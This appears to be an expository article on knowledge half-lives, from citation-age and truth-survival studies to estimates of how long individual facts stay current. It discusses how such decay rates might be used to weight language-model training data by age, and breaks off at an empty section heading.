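# Knowledge half-lives and the weighting of training data by age

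## What a knowledge half-life is, and how a language model goes out of date

A knowledge half-life is the time after which half of a body of knowledge is no longer used, no longer considered true or no longer current. The phrase comes from the physics of radioactive decay. Librarians borrowed it to plan their collections, and physicians used it to ask how long medical findings last. It now matters for building language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, because they learn from a very large body of text, much of it years old. Whether old text should count for less in training depends on how quickly its subject goes out of date.

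Knowledge goes out of date much faster in some subjects than in others. Anyone who wanted a least-squares fit (the line or plane that passes closest to a set of points) from PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, used to write `torch.lstsq(B, A)`. The manual page for PyTorch's *torch.lstsq* marks that call as deprecated and gives the replacement, `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`, which takes the two arguments in the opposite order. The change dates from version 1.9, released on 15 June 2021 (PyTorch, 2021). By version 2.6, the old function only raises an error, as the source file PyTorch's *_linalg_utils.py* shows. The theorem behind both calls has not changed. The best fit is still the one whose errors are orthogonal to every column of A, and a proof of this from 1850 would still be valid.

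A tutorial from 2020 may therefore explain the mathematics correctly but give a line of code that fails. Half-updated knowledge can be worse than old knowledge. For example, `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)`, which combines the new function name with the old argument order, can run without an error and solve the wrong problem.

### The half-life formula

*The “half‐life” of some scientific and technical literatures* (Burton and Kebler, 1960) set out the analogy between radioactive substances and ageing scientific literature. Samuel Arbesman, an applied mathematician, later extended it to facts in general. Nobody can predict when a single atom of uranium will decay, but half of any lump will decay in 704 million years. According to Gardner's *There Are No Eternal Facts*, Arbesman argues that, similarly, nobody can predict the fate of any one fact, but a whole field loses facts at a regular rate,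 which differs from field to field.

In its simplest form the analogy gives an exponential curve. If h is the half-life in years, the share of a body of knowledge that survives to age a is

S(a) = 2^(−a/h)

The curve follows from the single assumption that the hazard, the rate at which surviving items fail, has the same value λ at every age. Then S(a) = e^(−λa), and setting S(h) to one half gives λ = ln 2 / h, or roughly 0.69 divided by the half-life.

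With a half-life of 2 years, ten years is five half-lives, so 1/32 of the original stock (about 3%) is left. With a half-life of 30 years, ten years is a third of a half-life, and about 79% is left. The hazards are 0.35 and 0.023 a year. Because the stock shrinks during the year, the loss over twelve months is slightly smaller than the hazard, at 29% for the 2-year half-life and 2.3% for the 30-year one.

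A single half-life cannot accurately describe a collection whose parts age at different rates. Suppose half of a collection is software notes with a half-life of 2 years and the other half is engineering principles with a half-life of 30 years. After ten years, 41% of the whole survives, which matches a single half-life of about 7.8 years. Using that figure for each part separately would overstate the surviving share of the notes thirteenfold and understate that of the principles by about half. The figure also becomes inaccurate for the whole collection at later dates. At thirty years it implies that 7% survives, but the actual share is 25%, nearly all of it principles.

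This supports setting decay rates by domain, and some designers already do so with assumed rates. *ANML* (2026), a scheme for crediting contributions to machine learning, multiplies each contribution by e^(−δ × age), where the decay rate δ depends on the field. Its rates and half-lives are listed below, with the share of a contribution that remains after ten years.

| Domain | Decay rate per year | Half-life | Left after 10 years |
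|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theory | 0.001 | about 700 years | 99% |
| Established science | 0.01 | about 70 years | 90% |
| Fast-moving machine-learning research | 0.1 | about 7 years | 37% |
| Breaking news and current events | 0.5 or more | about 1.4 years or less | under 1% |

The designers chose these round numbers without basing them on measurements. The ordering is believable, but whether the half-life for machine-learning research should be 7 years or 3 is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the half-life is supposed to measure.

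### Use, truth and currency

Writers on the subject apply the term to three different properties of knowledge, often without saying which.

In library science, "half-life" describes how documents fall out of use, since they do not disintegrate as atoms do. Line (1970), in *THE ‘HALF‐LIFE’ OF PERIODICAL LITERATURE*, explains that the term therefore means "half the active life", which researchers commonly take as the time during which half of the currently active literature appeared. If half of the papers that a field cites this year came out in the last eight years, its citation half-life is eight years. This is weak evidence about whether the older papers are right, because people stop citing work that is still valid. For example, hardly anyone who fits a line by least squares cites Gauss.

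Popular accounts tend to blur the difference between information being refuted and information falling out of use. Gardner gives a half-life of about 13 years for the information in a physics textbook and a bit more than nine for an economics textbook, right after a sentence about facts being "overturned". It seems unlikely that physicists refute half of a textbook every 13 years, since most of the mechanics and optics in it was established before today's teachers were born. The figure would be unremarkable if it described how quickly the information falls out of use.

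Measuring a half-life of truth requires someone to go back and judge old claims. Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) did this in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* for 474 articles and meta-analyses on cirrhosis and hepatitis from 1945 to 1999, and found a half-life of 45 years. In a later update, *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010), liver specialists judged 60% of the conclusions still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false, and the half-life was again 45 years. But the calculation counts obsolete conclusions as failures along with false ones, even though the judges' category was "obsolete but not false", so a half-life for falsehood alone would be longer.

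The same data do not follow the exponential formula. A constant hazard with a 45-year half-life implies that 73% of conclusions survive twenty years and 54% survive forty, but Poynard and colleagues report 85% and 52%. Their figures imply a hazard of about 0.8% a year over the first two decades and 2.5% over the next two, so the conclusions failed at a higher rate as they aged. The dates are approximate because the team had to estimate when each conclusion had failed, but the gap is large enough to show that a half-life can fairly summarize a curve that is not exponential.

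Being current is the property that matters most for a chatbot's answers. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) divides questions into "evergreen" ones, whose answers stay the same, and "mutable" ones, whose answers change. TriviaQA, a widely used set of test questions from 2017, includes a question about the current Attorney General for England and Wales, with Dominic Grieve as the expected answer. By 2025 the right answer was Richard Hermer. A new answer replaced the old one, which is called supersession, but the old one was not refuted and remains true of its own time. A statement that includes its date does not age. It is still true that James Borrego coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in 2019, even though Charles Lee had the job in 2024.

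Facts that change slowly are awkward because people seldom think to check them. They do check a share price, since they expect it to be stale by tomorrow. Arbesman (2010), in *Warning*, points to facts that people treat as fixed but that change within a lifetime, such as the Earth's population. Many of his readers had learned that it was 5 or 6 billion, but it was about 6.8 billion when he wrote.

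### How a language model acquires its knowledge

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments. If many pages name Lee as the Hornets' coach, "Lee" becomes a likely way to complete a sentence naming the team's coach.

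The usual measure of success at this task is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the actual tokens. For a text of T tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it) )

A model that gives every actual token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity weights all tokens equally, so it is a poor way to detect stale facts. In a 100-token passage about a team, for example, the one thing a reader wants may be a single token, the new coach's name. If the probability of that token falls from one in ten to one in a thousand while the others stay at one in ten, perplexity rises only from 10 to about 10.5.

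Most of the text comes from the web, particularly from Common Crawl, which publishes regular snapshots of it. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes 2.10 billion pages fetched between 2 and 18 June. Of these, 479 million came from addresses the crawler had never visited, so more than three quarters came from addresses already known. A snapshot's date is therefore the latest date a page could have been written, and the page may be much older.

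Developers combine many snapshots with other sources in set proportions, called the data mixture. *Dolma 3 Mix* is a public example. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of language models trained on it, lists its shares as 76% Common Crawl text, 13.6% scientific PDFs, 6.9% computer code, 2.6% mathematics, 0.9% papers from the preprint server arXiv and 0.04% Wikipedia. The list does not divide the data by age. The proportions can also change during training. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report, on an open model whose data comes from the same family, describes a second stage called midtraining, which uses 100 billion tokens from a separate mixture.

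Once training stops, later pages cannot affect the model's parameters. The training cutoff is the date of the newest text in the training data. For one older model still in service, Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and a retirement date no sooner than June 2027. People may therefore be asking it questions some seventeen months after its data ends. For facts with a currency half-life of two years, only about 61% of the answers current at the cutoff will still be current by then. The model's effective cutoff, the date that best matches its knowledge of a subject, may be earlier than its training cutoff.

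Developers have two main ways to close the gap. One is continued pretraining, which trains the finished model further on new text with the same next-word objective. A known risk is forgetting, where the later training makes the model less accurate on earlier material. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) attributes this to a standard model's inability to tell new text from old. Developers usually counter forgetting with replay, which mixes some of the older text back in. Any test of such an update needs separate scores for retained and newly acquired knowledge, because a single average would hide the difference. *When to Review* (2026) therefore uses an old and a new corpus for both Wikipedia and code.

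Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. A search system ranks a collection of documents and passes the highest-ranked ones to the model along with the user's question. The ranking can account for age with the same formula. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) scores documents partly by 0.5^(age/h), where the half-life h is 14 days by default. An old document that ranks low for one query stays in the collection and can be retrieved by another, whereas text that a developer leaves out of pretraining is harder to recover.

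### Why ignoring age is also a choice of weights

In ordinary pretraining, developers filter and deduplicate the snapshots, then shuffle them together. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, describe this as treating the corpus as "a timeless pool of information". A decay function turns a document's age into a weight, and a uniform shuffle amounts to one that gives every document a weight of 1, whatever its age. This isn't neutral, because it is the weighting one would choose if every subject had an infinite half-life. Each year's influence then depends on how much of its text is online and passes the filters.

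Suppose the training pool holds five pages from 2019 that name Borrego as the Hornets' coach and one page from 2024 that names Lee. A uniform shuffle presents the outdated name five times as often as the current one. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes a common result of such conflicts, in which a model averages incompatible facts and merges separate presidencies into one blurred representation. Weighting the pages as of 2026 with a half-life of two years gives the five old pages a combined weight of 0.44 and the new page a weight of 0.50, so the current coach's name counts slightly more. But the same rule gives a proof posted in 2006 a weight of about one thousandth, even if the proof is still valid.

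How much that would hurt depends on whether anyone has written the proof down again since. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) starts from the intuition that some knowledge appears consistently in every year's crawl, while the prevalence of other knowledge varies. A famous theorem appears in both the 2013 crawl and this year's, so a model could probably learn it from recent text alone. An obscure lemma, or the details of a minor historical event, may exist only on old pages. To preserve such material, a developer can set a floor, which is a minimum weight for every document, or give the whole domain a longer half-life.

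Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, observe that developers tune their mixtures for domain and quality without directly accounting for age, and suggest that they could sample old text less often while keeping historical coverage. For example, a developer could keep code at 7% of the mixture but draw more of it from recent years, while leaving mathematics unchanged. It is still an open question whether recency weighting, with a separate rate for each domain, makes a model more accurate about the present without erasing lasting knowledge. A half-life alone is not enough to set the weights, because a model may still learn grammar, reasoning or history from a page whose facts are out of date.

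## Estimating how fast a field's literature ages

Citations are the oldest and most plentiful evidence of how quickly knowledge ages. Research papers list the earlier work they draw on, with dates, so an index of those lists shows how old a field's sources are. This gives a half-life of use, which measures how long researchers keep citing a field's work. For liver disease, researchers have also measured how long findings remain true, and that half-life is about eight times as long.

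### Looking back and looking forward

The usual way to calculate a half-life is to take every citation that a field's papers made in a single year and find the median age of the cited work. Suppose there are 1,000 citations, of which 430 go to work from the latest four calendar years and 90 to work from the year before that. Counting from the newest, the 500th citation is the 70th of the 90 from that fifth year, so the half-life is about 4.8 years.

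An analyst can do the same for the citations a journal receives. *Journal Citation Reports*, a commercial index, publishes this figure as the "cited half-life". *Reviving the past* (2015) gives the example of journals on energy and fuels, whose cited half-life was 7.0 years in 2003.

The alternative is to take the papers published in one year and follow their citations forward until half have arrived. This is closer to a physicist's half-life, but nobody knows a paper's total until people have stopped citing it. Egghe and Rousseau (2000) point out in *Aging, obsolescence, impact, growth and utilization* that such a study in principle never ends. Researchers therefore use something they can observe sooner. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) measures the time from the year when a paper's share of citations peaks to the last year when the share is at half that peak. By this measure,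 the average half-life has risen in every discipline.

Burton and Kebler usually get credit for introducing the term "half-life" to library science, but Száva‐Kováts (2002), in *Unfounded attribution of the “half‐life” index‐number of literature obsolescence*, shows that they were among its critics. His longer account in Hungarian, *A szakirodalom-avulás „felezési idő" mutatószámának a Burton-Kebler szerzőpároshoz való kötése* (2002), traces the term to 1944, when Gosnell assumed that the number of useful titles in a library falls by 5% with each year of age and calculated a half-life of about fourteen years. By 1958 the physicist J. D. Bernal was distinguishing a "true" half-life, which looks forward from publication, from a "back" half-life, which researchers could measure.

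Burton and Kebler complained that librarians used the word imprecisely, since old literature becomes "unused, but not unusable". They still calculated half-lives for nine fields, but in 1961 Burton proposed replacing the term with "median age". It's a pity the new name did not catch on, because it doesn't imply decay.

### Half-lives by field

*Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature* (Davis and Cochran, 2015) provides the broadest set of values, based on an analysis of 13,455 journals from 1997 to 2013. The mean cited half-life was 6.5 years and grew by 0.13 years annually. The table shows some of the paper's subject categories.

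| Subject category | Mean cited half-life, years | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| History | 10.7 | +0.02 |
| Mathematics | 9.9 | +0.03 |
| Entomology | 9.2 | +0.08 |
| Economics | 8.7 | +0.09 |
| Biology | 8.1 | +0.17 |
| Computer science, theory and methods | 8.1 | +0.07 |
| Physics, multidisciplinary | 8.0 | +0.10 |
| Software engineering | 7.8 | +0.07 |
| Medicine, general and internal | 7.2 | +0.04 |
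| Energy and fuels | 7.2 | −0.11 |
| Artificial intelligence | 6.9 | +0.10 |
| Particle physics | 5.9 | +0.12 |
| Gastroenterology and hepatology | 5.8 | +0.12 |
| Oncology | 5.6 | +0.09 |

The fields fall in roughly the expected order, but the differences between them are small. The ANML scheme assigns mathematics and machine-learning research half-lives that differ a hundredfold, while the citation half-life of mathematics is less than one and a half times that of artificial intelligence. Part of the reason is that the index reports any half-life above ten years as ">10", and Davis and Cochran entered these cases, about 17.5% of the total, as 11. History, at 10.7, is almost at this maximum, so its actual half-life could be much longer.

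New journals distort the fast end of the range. A journal that started four years ago cannot have a cited half-life of more than about four years, because there are no older articles in it to cite. Journals that were in the index throughout the period had a mean half-life of 7.1 years, compared with 5.1 years for the rest, most of which joined later or changed their names.

Line had already repeated Bourne's warning that results varied so widely between studies that published half-lives could not reliably distinguish one field from another. In 1958, for example, Bernal put the back half-life at about two years for physics and fifteen for biology, but Davis and Cochran's values for the two subjects are practically equal.

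Other researchers have counted the references in papers instead of the citations journals receive. *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature* (Larivière, Archambault and Gingras, 2007) covered more than a century of science and medicine. *Does knowledge have a half-life?* (Chow, Tateishi and colleagues) sampled 17,895 references from eight leading journals, leaving out those in the methods sections. Two 2024 studies cover computer science. *Citation Amnesia* compared natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) with other fields, and *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger) examined about 300,000 papers on arXiv.

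| Study | Literature | Measure | Age of references, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larivière and colleagues | Natural sciences and engineering | Median | about 4.5 in 1955, over 7 in 2004 |
| Larivière and colleagues | Medicine | Median | about 4.5 in 1955, 5.5 in 2004 |
| Chow and colleagues | General medical journals, 1996–2020 | Mean | 7.2 |
| Chow and colleagues | General science journals, 1996–2020 | Mean | 7.9 |
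| *Citation Amnesia* | Natural language processing | Mean | 9.4 |
| *Citation Amnesia* | Machine learning | Mean | 9.6 |
| *Citation Amnesia* | Economics | Mean | 10.4 |
| *Citation Amnesia* | Philosophy | Mean | 11.7 |
| Nguyen and Eger | Artificial intelligence on arXiv | Mean | above 12 in 2013, below 7 in 2022 |

A few very old references pull the mean age upward, so it normally exceeds the half-life, which is the median age. If the ages in Chow and colleagues' sample followed an exponential curve with their overall mean of 7.5 years, the median would be 5.2 years, and 74% of references would be less than ten years old. The actual share under ten years old was 72% in the science journals and 76% in the medical ones, so a half-life of about five years is a fair estimate for both.

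In most fields, the age of cited work has been rising. Davis and Cochran found longer half-lives in 209 of the 229 categories they could follow throughout, with the exceptions mainly in chemistry and engineering. *Back to the past* (2016) found the same pattern by comparing 2003 with 2013. Larivière and colleagues date the start of the rise to around 1970, long before online archives and better search engines, though these may have contributed later.

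In artificial intelligence, by contrast, the mean age of references in arXiv papers roughly halved in the decade to 2022. Nguyen and Eger attribute the decline to new knowledge appearing at ever shorter intervals. Davis and Cochran's table ends in 2013, when the half-life of the field's journals was still rising, so a decay rate for machine-learning text taken from it would be out of date.

### How growth makes a literature look younger

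If a field doubles in size every ten years, half of its papers are less than ten years old. If researchers chose their references at random from all of those papers, old and new, the field's citation half-life would be ten years, even though nobody preferred newer papers. Line raised this objection in 1970, distinguishing the apparent obsolescence of a literature from its real obsolescence.

The correction follows from two assumptions. The first is that the number of papers published each year grows at a steady rate g, so that for every paper from this year there are e^(−ga) papers from a years ago. The other is that an author's chance of citing any particular paper falls with its age at a steady rate r, in proportion to e^(−ra). The number of citations going to papers of age a is then proportional to

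e^(−ra) × e^(−ga) = e^(−(r + g)a)

The apparent rate of ageing is therefore the real rate plus the growth rate. Since a half-life is ln 2 divided by a rate, and a doubling time D is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, the half-lives obey

1/h(apparent) = 1/h(real) + 1/D

If the literature doubles every 15 years, Davis and Cochran's mean of 6.5 years gives 1/h(real) = 1/6.5 − 1/15 = 0.087, or a real half-life of about 11.5 years. *Science of science* (2022) gives a similar example for libraries. If a literature grows by 5% a year, a median citation age of 7 years corresponds to a real half-life of almost 14 years, so a librarian who discarded books after 7 years would do so far too early.

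The correction also widens the gap between fields. If both literatures double every 15 years, oncology's half-life rises from 5.6 to 8.9 years and history's from 10.7 to about 38. An apparent half-life can't exceed the doubling time, because even a literature that never aged would show a half-life equal to its doubling time.

Growth also explains why the two directions of measurement disagree. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes the backward-looking curve as steeper than the forward-looking one. A paper from 1990 loses its appeal with age, but its citations fall more slowly because the number of authors who might cite it keeps rising. Dividing each year's count by all the citations made in that year removes this effect, and the two curves then match.

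The world wars provide a rough test of how growth affects the age of cited work. Scientists published fewer papers during both wars, and Larivière and colleagues found that the age of cited work rose sharply. They also attribute the increase since the 1970s to slower growth, and suggest that researchers cite almost as if they were drawing papers at random from the existing stock. That may explain the trend, but random citation would make references older than they are. A literature that doubles every 15 years has a median age of 15 years, about twice the median age of the references that scientists and engineers gave in 2004. *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* (2023) more plausibly attributes the preference for recent work both to new papers crowding out old ones and to real obsolescence.

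Brookes (1970), in *THE GROWTH, UTILITY, AND OBSOLESCENCE OF SCIENTIFIC PERIODICAL LITERATURE*, immediately objected to Line's correction, calling it "questionable and impractical", partly because of sampling errors. Sampling error is a serious practical problem here because the formula subtracts one uncertain number from another. If the apparent half-life is between 6 and 7 years and the doubling time is between 12 and 18, the real half-life could be anywhere from 9 to 17 years.

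The right growth rate to use is also unclear. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that total citations grow by about 5% a year, doubling every 13.6 years. Using that rate would raise the real half-life in the example to 12.5 years. But some of that growth comes from longer reference lists, and only growth in the number of papers crowds out older ones.

Others thought that ignoring growth was worse. According to *THE USE OF OLDER LITERATURE AND ITS OBSOLESCENCE*, both half-life and Brookes's own measures fail a simple test of suitability unless they are corrected for growth. The paper recommends counting uses per item. Egghe and Rousseau later proved that correcting a citation curve for growth gives the same result as counting citations per item, that is, dividing the citations to each year's papers by the number of papers published that year. They conclude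 that growth influences ageing but does not cause it.

Comparisons between literatures have not settled how strongly growth affects half-life. *Quantifying the Online Long-Term Interest in Research* (2022) describes two studies with different results. Gupta's 1998 study of theoretical population genetics found that growth and half-life might be unrelated, while Sangam's 1999 study of psychology found that faster growth went with greater obsolescence. The formula predicts that faster growth shortens the half-life only if the real rate stays the same, so neither result refutes it. *THE AGING OF SCIENTIFIC LITERATURE* shows that the real rate can vary even within science, with journals used as archives aging more slowly than those that support a research front.

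### Asking specialists what is still true

Measures of how much a literature is used don't show how much of it is still true, even after correcting for growth. Surgeons were among the first to try measuring truth directly. According to Seo (2020) in *The Half-Life of the Truth*, Hall and Platell used abstracts published in a surgical journal between 1935 and 1994 to estimate in 1997 that surgical statements lose truth at 0.75% a year, with a half-life of 45 years.

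An annual loss of 0.75% doesn't obviously fit a half-life of 45 years. If 0.75% of the surviving statements failed each year, half would be left after 92 years. If the share of surviving statements instead fell from 100% by 0.75 percentage points a year, it would reach half after 67 years. A half-life of 45 years would fit a straight line that starts at 84%, meaning the judges rejected about one in six of even the newest statements. This is only a guess at how Hall and Platell arrived at their figure, but a later study of the same kind makes it more plausible.

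In *Half-life of surgical truth in general surgery* (2021), James, Smith and colleagues asked 15 senior surgeons to judge 293 conclusions from the *British Journal of Surgery*, taken at five-year intervals since 1913. The surgeons accepted 137 of them, or 47%. In a linear fit, the share accepted fell by 0.25 percentage points per year of age, and the team reported a half-life of 200 years.

That is the time the line takes to fall by 50 points, not the age at which half of the conclusions have failed. Extended in both directions, the line covers an "era" of surgical knowledge from 1769 to 2176, which fits a rise from 0% to 100% over about 400 years. On such a line, the surgeons would accept only about 62% of conclusions published in 2021 and half of those published around 1972. So the age at which half are no longer held true is roughly 50 years, close to Hall and Platell's 45.

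If judges reject more than a third of brand-new conclusions, much of the falsehood in a literature has nothing to do with age, and giving recent papers more weight will not remove it.

Poynard and colleagues' study of liver disease is the most careful of these attempts. Six liver specialists each read one sentence from every abstract, in random order and without knowing the date, journal or type of study. A verdict counted only if at least three of them agreed on it.

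The first results, from 2002, seemed to show that conclusions fail much faster once they are old. Half still held after 45 years, but *Keeping up with medical 'truth'* (Clough, 2002) gives the reported figure after 50 years as 26%. A constant hazard with a 45-year half-life would leave 46%, so the fall from 50% to 26% in five years looks like strong evidence against an exponential curve.

Most of that fall probably comes from the way the team dated the failures. In the first analysis, they treated every conclusion the judges rejected as having failed in 2000, the year of the assessment, so a 1950 finding refuted in 1960 would have counted as surviving for 50 years. This made survival look too high at younger ages and concentrated failures at the oldest ones. After criticism, Poynard and colleagues estimated the year of each failure for their 2010 paper. When they split the articles by the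 first author's citation record, 50% of conclusions in one half and 46% in the other survived for 50 years, almost exactly what a constant hazard predicts. A different split in the same table gives 35% for nearly all the articles, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The remaining sign that the hazard rises with age is the better-than-expected survival at 20 years.

The change in dating also removed the most surprising result of the 2002 study. Poynard and colleagues had found that only 57% of conclusions from meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, survived twenty years, against 85% for randomized trials and 87% for non-randomized studies. Every meta-analysis in the sample dated from 1980 or later, so a false conclusion from one could only be recorded as failing at twenty years or less, while a false conclusion from 1950 was recorded as lasting fifty years. In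 the update, 25-year survival was 87% for meta-analyses, 92% for randomized trials and 87% for non-randomized studies, with no significant difference.

In the update, negative conclusions still lasted longer than positive ones, with 72% surviving 50 years compared with 40%. The judges rated a quarter of the positive conclusions obsolete but only 2% of the negative ones. This makes sense, because a better drug makes an older effective drug obsolete, but nothing replaces a correct finding that a treatment does not work. A single decay rate for all of hepatology would therefore be wrong for both kinds of finding.

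The update also provides a small test of the 45-year half-life, and the result fits it poorly. If conclusions failed at a constant rate with that half-life, about 37 of the 285 that the panel accepted in 2000 would have failed by 2009. The new panel overturned three, and restored two that the old one had rejected. Liver research may have been that stable for nine years, but the judges may also have been slow to notice failures, because they started from the earlier verdicts and changed them only where at least three of the five wanted to.

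### From citation ages to training weights

Popular figures for the half-life of knowledge often measure how long work is cited rather than how long its claims hold up. Gardner gives no source for Arbesman's textbook half-lives, but they probably come from Rong Tang's 2008 study of how long scholars cite academic books. For psychology, *Are you gonna publish that?* says half of a body of knowledge becomes "disproven or obsolete" in 7 to 9 years, but Davis and Cochran report a similar citation half-life, 8.5 years, for psychology journals. Gardner also warns medical students that almost everything they learn will probably need replacing or updating within five years, but Poynard's judges still accepted 60% of conclusions that were 10 to 64 years old.

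Journals in gastroenterology and hepatology have a citation half-life of 5.8 years. A developer who mistook this for the rate at which findings become outdated, and halved the weight of liver research every 5.8 years, would give a twenty-year-old paper 9% of the weight of a new one, even though about 85% of conclusions still hold at that age. Correcting for growth in the literature, assuming it doubles every 15 years, lengthens the half-life only to 9.4 years.

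Researchers stop citing a result for several reasons, which can't be told apart from citation counts alone. The result may be false, which is a good reason to give it less weight. It may have become so familiar that nobody credits it, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1949 and Eugene Garfield later popularized as "obliteration by incorporation". In that case the original paper may be dispensable, but only because newer text repeats what it established. Or the paper may just look old. Chow and colleagues began their study after a reviewer asked one of them to replace a good article from 2005 with something more recent. While they were writing it up, another reviewer recommended dropping references more than a decade old. Text that has gone out of fashion in this way is the riskiest to discard, because newer text may not contain the same information.

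If a developer wants the training data to reflect what a field currently uses, the real half-life is the one to apply to each document. The corpus already contains more new papers than old ones because the literature has grown, so applying the apparent half-life would count that growth twice. In the example above, a ten-year-old paper would get a weight of 34% with the apparent half-life of 6.5 years and 55% with the real half-life of 11.5 years.

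Even a corrected rate can be badly wrong for part of a field. Entomology journals have a citation half-life of 9.2 years, which would give a century-old paper a weight of about one two-thousandth. But *Ozymandias*, a study of data on Australian animals, describes the literature that names and classifies species as "essentially ageless". When a species has several competing names, scientists generally use the oldest. They also write so little about most insects that a century-old paper may be the only one to mention a particular beetle.

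## Estimating how long individual facts stay current

Citation ages describe how people use whole papers. To learn how long a single fact stays current, researchers need a record of when its value changed, which several public sources provide. Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia, attaches start and end dates to many statements. Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, and software projects log every change to their code.

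### Turning a record of changes into lifetimes

Here, a fact has a subject, a relation and a value. In the earlier basketball example, the subject is the Charlotte Hornets, the relation is "head coach" and the value in 2024 is Charles Lee. A value's lifetime lasts from the date it became true to the date another value replaced it. In software, the subject might be a function and the relation might be the correct way to call it, so a value lasts until a release changes the call.

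Edit dates are a poor guide to when facts changed. In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) manually checked 200 edits made in 2020 to the Wikidata entries of Premier League footballers. Only 9% reflected something new in the world, while 62% filled in older information and 29% were corrections. Counting every edit as a supersession would therefore give about eleven times the true number. The best filter was the date attached to the value. If an entry gives 2018 as the year Cristiano Ronaldo joined Juventus, the change belongs to 2018, regardless of when the edit was made. This rule correctly classified every sampled change of team, but few other properties have dates.

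The choice of facts can also bias the result. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* started from 482,000 dated Wikidata facts but kept only subjects with several values for the same relation. Fabre and colleagues kept only relations whose answers changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. These filters suit a test of changing knowledge, but they remove the most stable facts, so a half-life estimated from the remaining facts would be too short.

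Researchers must also decide how different a new value has to be to count as a supersession. Changing "UK" to "Britain" in someone's citizenship is an edit but not a supersession. In computer code, a similar decision more than doubles the measured lifespan. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, studied 32.5 million lines from 120 projects. The median life of a line is 1.3 years if it ends when someone moves or rewrites the line, and 3.0 years if it continues through rewrites until someone deletes the last version.

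Some values end without being replaced. When a footballer retires, no new club replaces his last one, and if the database leaves that entry open, the value looks extremely durable. The observation period should end when he retires. Gurov at first made a similar mistake with code, keeping rewritten lines under observation for an average of 1,081 days after they could no longer be deleted.

### Values that are still current

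At the end of any record, some values are still current. Their lifetimes are censored, meaning only a minimum is known. If a coach has been in the job for six years, his tenure will last at least six years.

The table shows six invented coaches. The last column uses the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the share of coaches who stay longer than each length of time. Whenever a coach loses the job, the method multiplies the previous estimate by the share of coaches still under observation who kept theirs.

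| Coach | Years in the job | Status when the record ends | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Replaced | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| B | 2 | Replaced | 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67 |
| C | 3 | Still in the job | 0.67 |
| D | 4 | Replaced | 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44 |
| E | 6 | Still in the job | 0.44 |
| F | 8 | Still in the job | 0.44 |

Coach C counts as still in the job at one and two years, then drops out of the calculation without counting as a departure. The estimated share of coaches still in the job first falls below half at four years, so the median tenure is four years. Using only the three coaches who have left would give a median of two years, and treating all six tenures as finished would give 3.5 years, which is still too short.

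The error is just as easy to make with a constant hazard. The correct estimate is the number of replacements divided by the total years observed. Here that is 3/24, or 0.125 a year, which gives a half-life of 5.5 years. Leaving out the coaches still in the job gives 3/7 a year and a half-life of 1.6 years.

The error can be even larger with real data. In the earlier *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026), Gurov reported a median life of 95.7 days among deleted lines and interpreted it as the end of a risky early phase, but has since withdrawn that interpretation because the figure excludes lines that survived. The corrected median is 3.0 years, about eleven times as long.

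*HALO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a method for removing outdated facts from databases of dated events, sets the half-life to half the average interval between updates. That average leaves out values that nobody has updated yet, which makes the estimate too short. The estimate would be too short even if every value had been updated, because the half-life is 0.69 times the average lifetime when facts are equally likely to change at any time. Filtering by this rule still improved predictions of future events for all five models tested, on all three datasets, so a decay rate can be useful even if it doesn't accurately measure how long facts last.

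### A hazard that changes with age

The exponential formula assumes that a value's age has no effect on its risk of supersession. The Weibull curve relaxes this assumption with one extra parameter, κ:

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

Here S(t) is the share of values still current at age t, and τ sets the time scale. About 37% of values outlive τ, whatever κ is. Setting S(t) to one half gives the half-life, τ(ln 2)^(1/κ). The hazard at age t is

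h(t) = (κ/τ) × (t/τ)^(κ−1)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. If κ is above 1, values become more likely to change as they age, and if it is below 1, they become less likely to.

Suppose τ is 4 years and κ is 0.5. The half-life is then 4 × (0.693)², or 1.9 years. A new value has a 0.49 probability of lasting two years, but a value that is already eight years old has a probability of S(10)/S(8), or 0.85, of lasting two more. Constant decay with the same half-life gives 0.49 in both cases. Under constant decay, only 6% of values last eight years, compared with 24% on the Weibull curve, so it would underweight old text whose facts are still current.

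Fitting the curve means finding the τ and κ that make the whole record most probable. A value superseded at age T contributes h(T) × S(T), the probability density for surviving to that age and then changing. A value that was still current when last observed, at age a, contributes only S(a), the probability of surviving to that age.

*Software evolution* (Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia, 2021) fitted Weibull curves to the lifespans of lines of code in 89 long-running projects. In the average project, about 30% of the lines still survived, and the typical median lifespan was 2.4 years. κ was below 1 in every project, which means that lines became less likely to be changed or removed as they aged. Its median was 0.52, close to the value in the example above. New code changes often as developers fix and adjust it, while old code may survive because it works or because developers are afraid to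 change it.

### Karhade's estimates for Wikipedia and medical records

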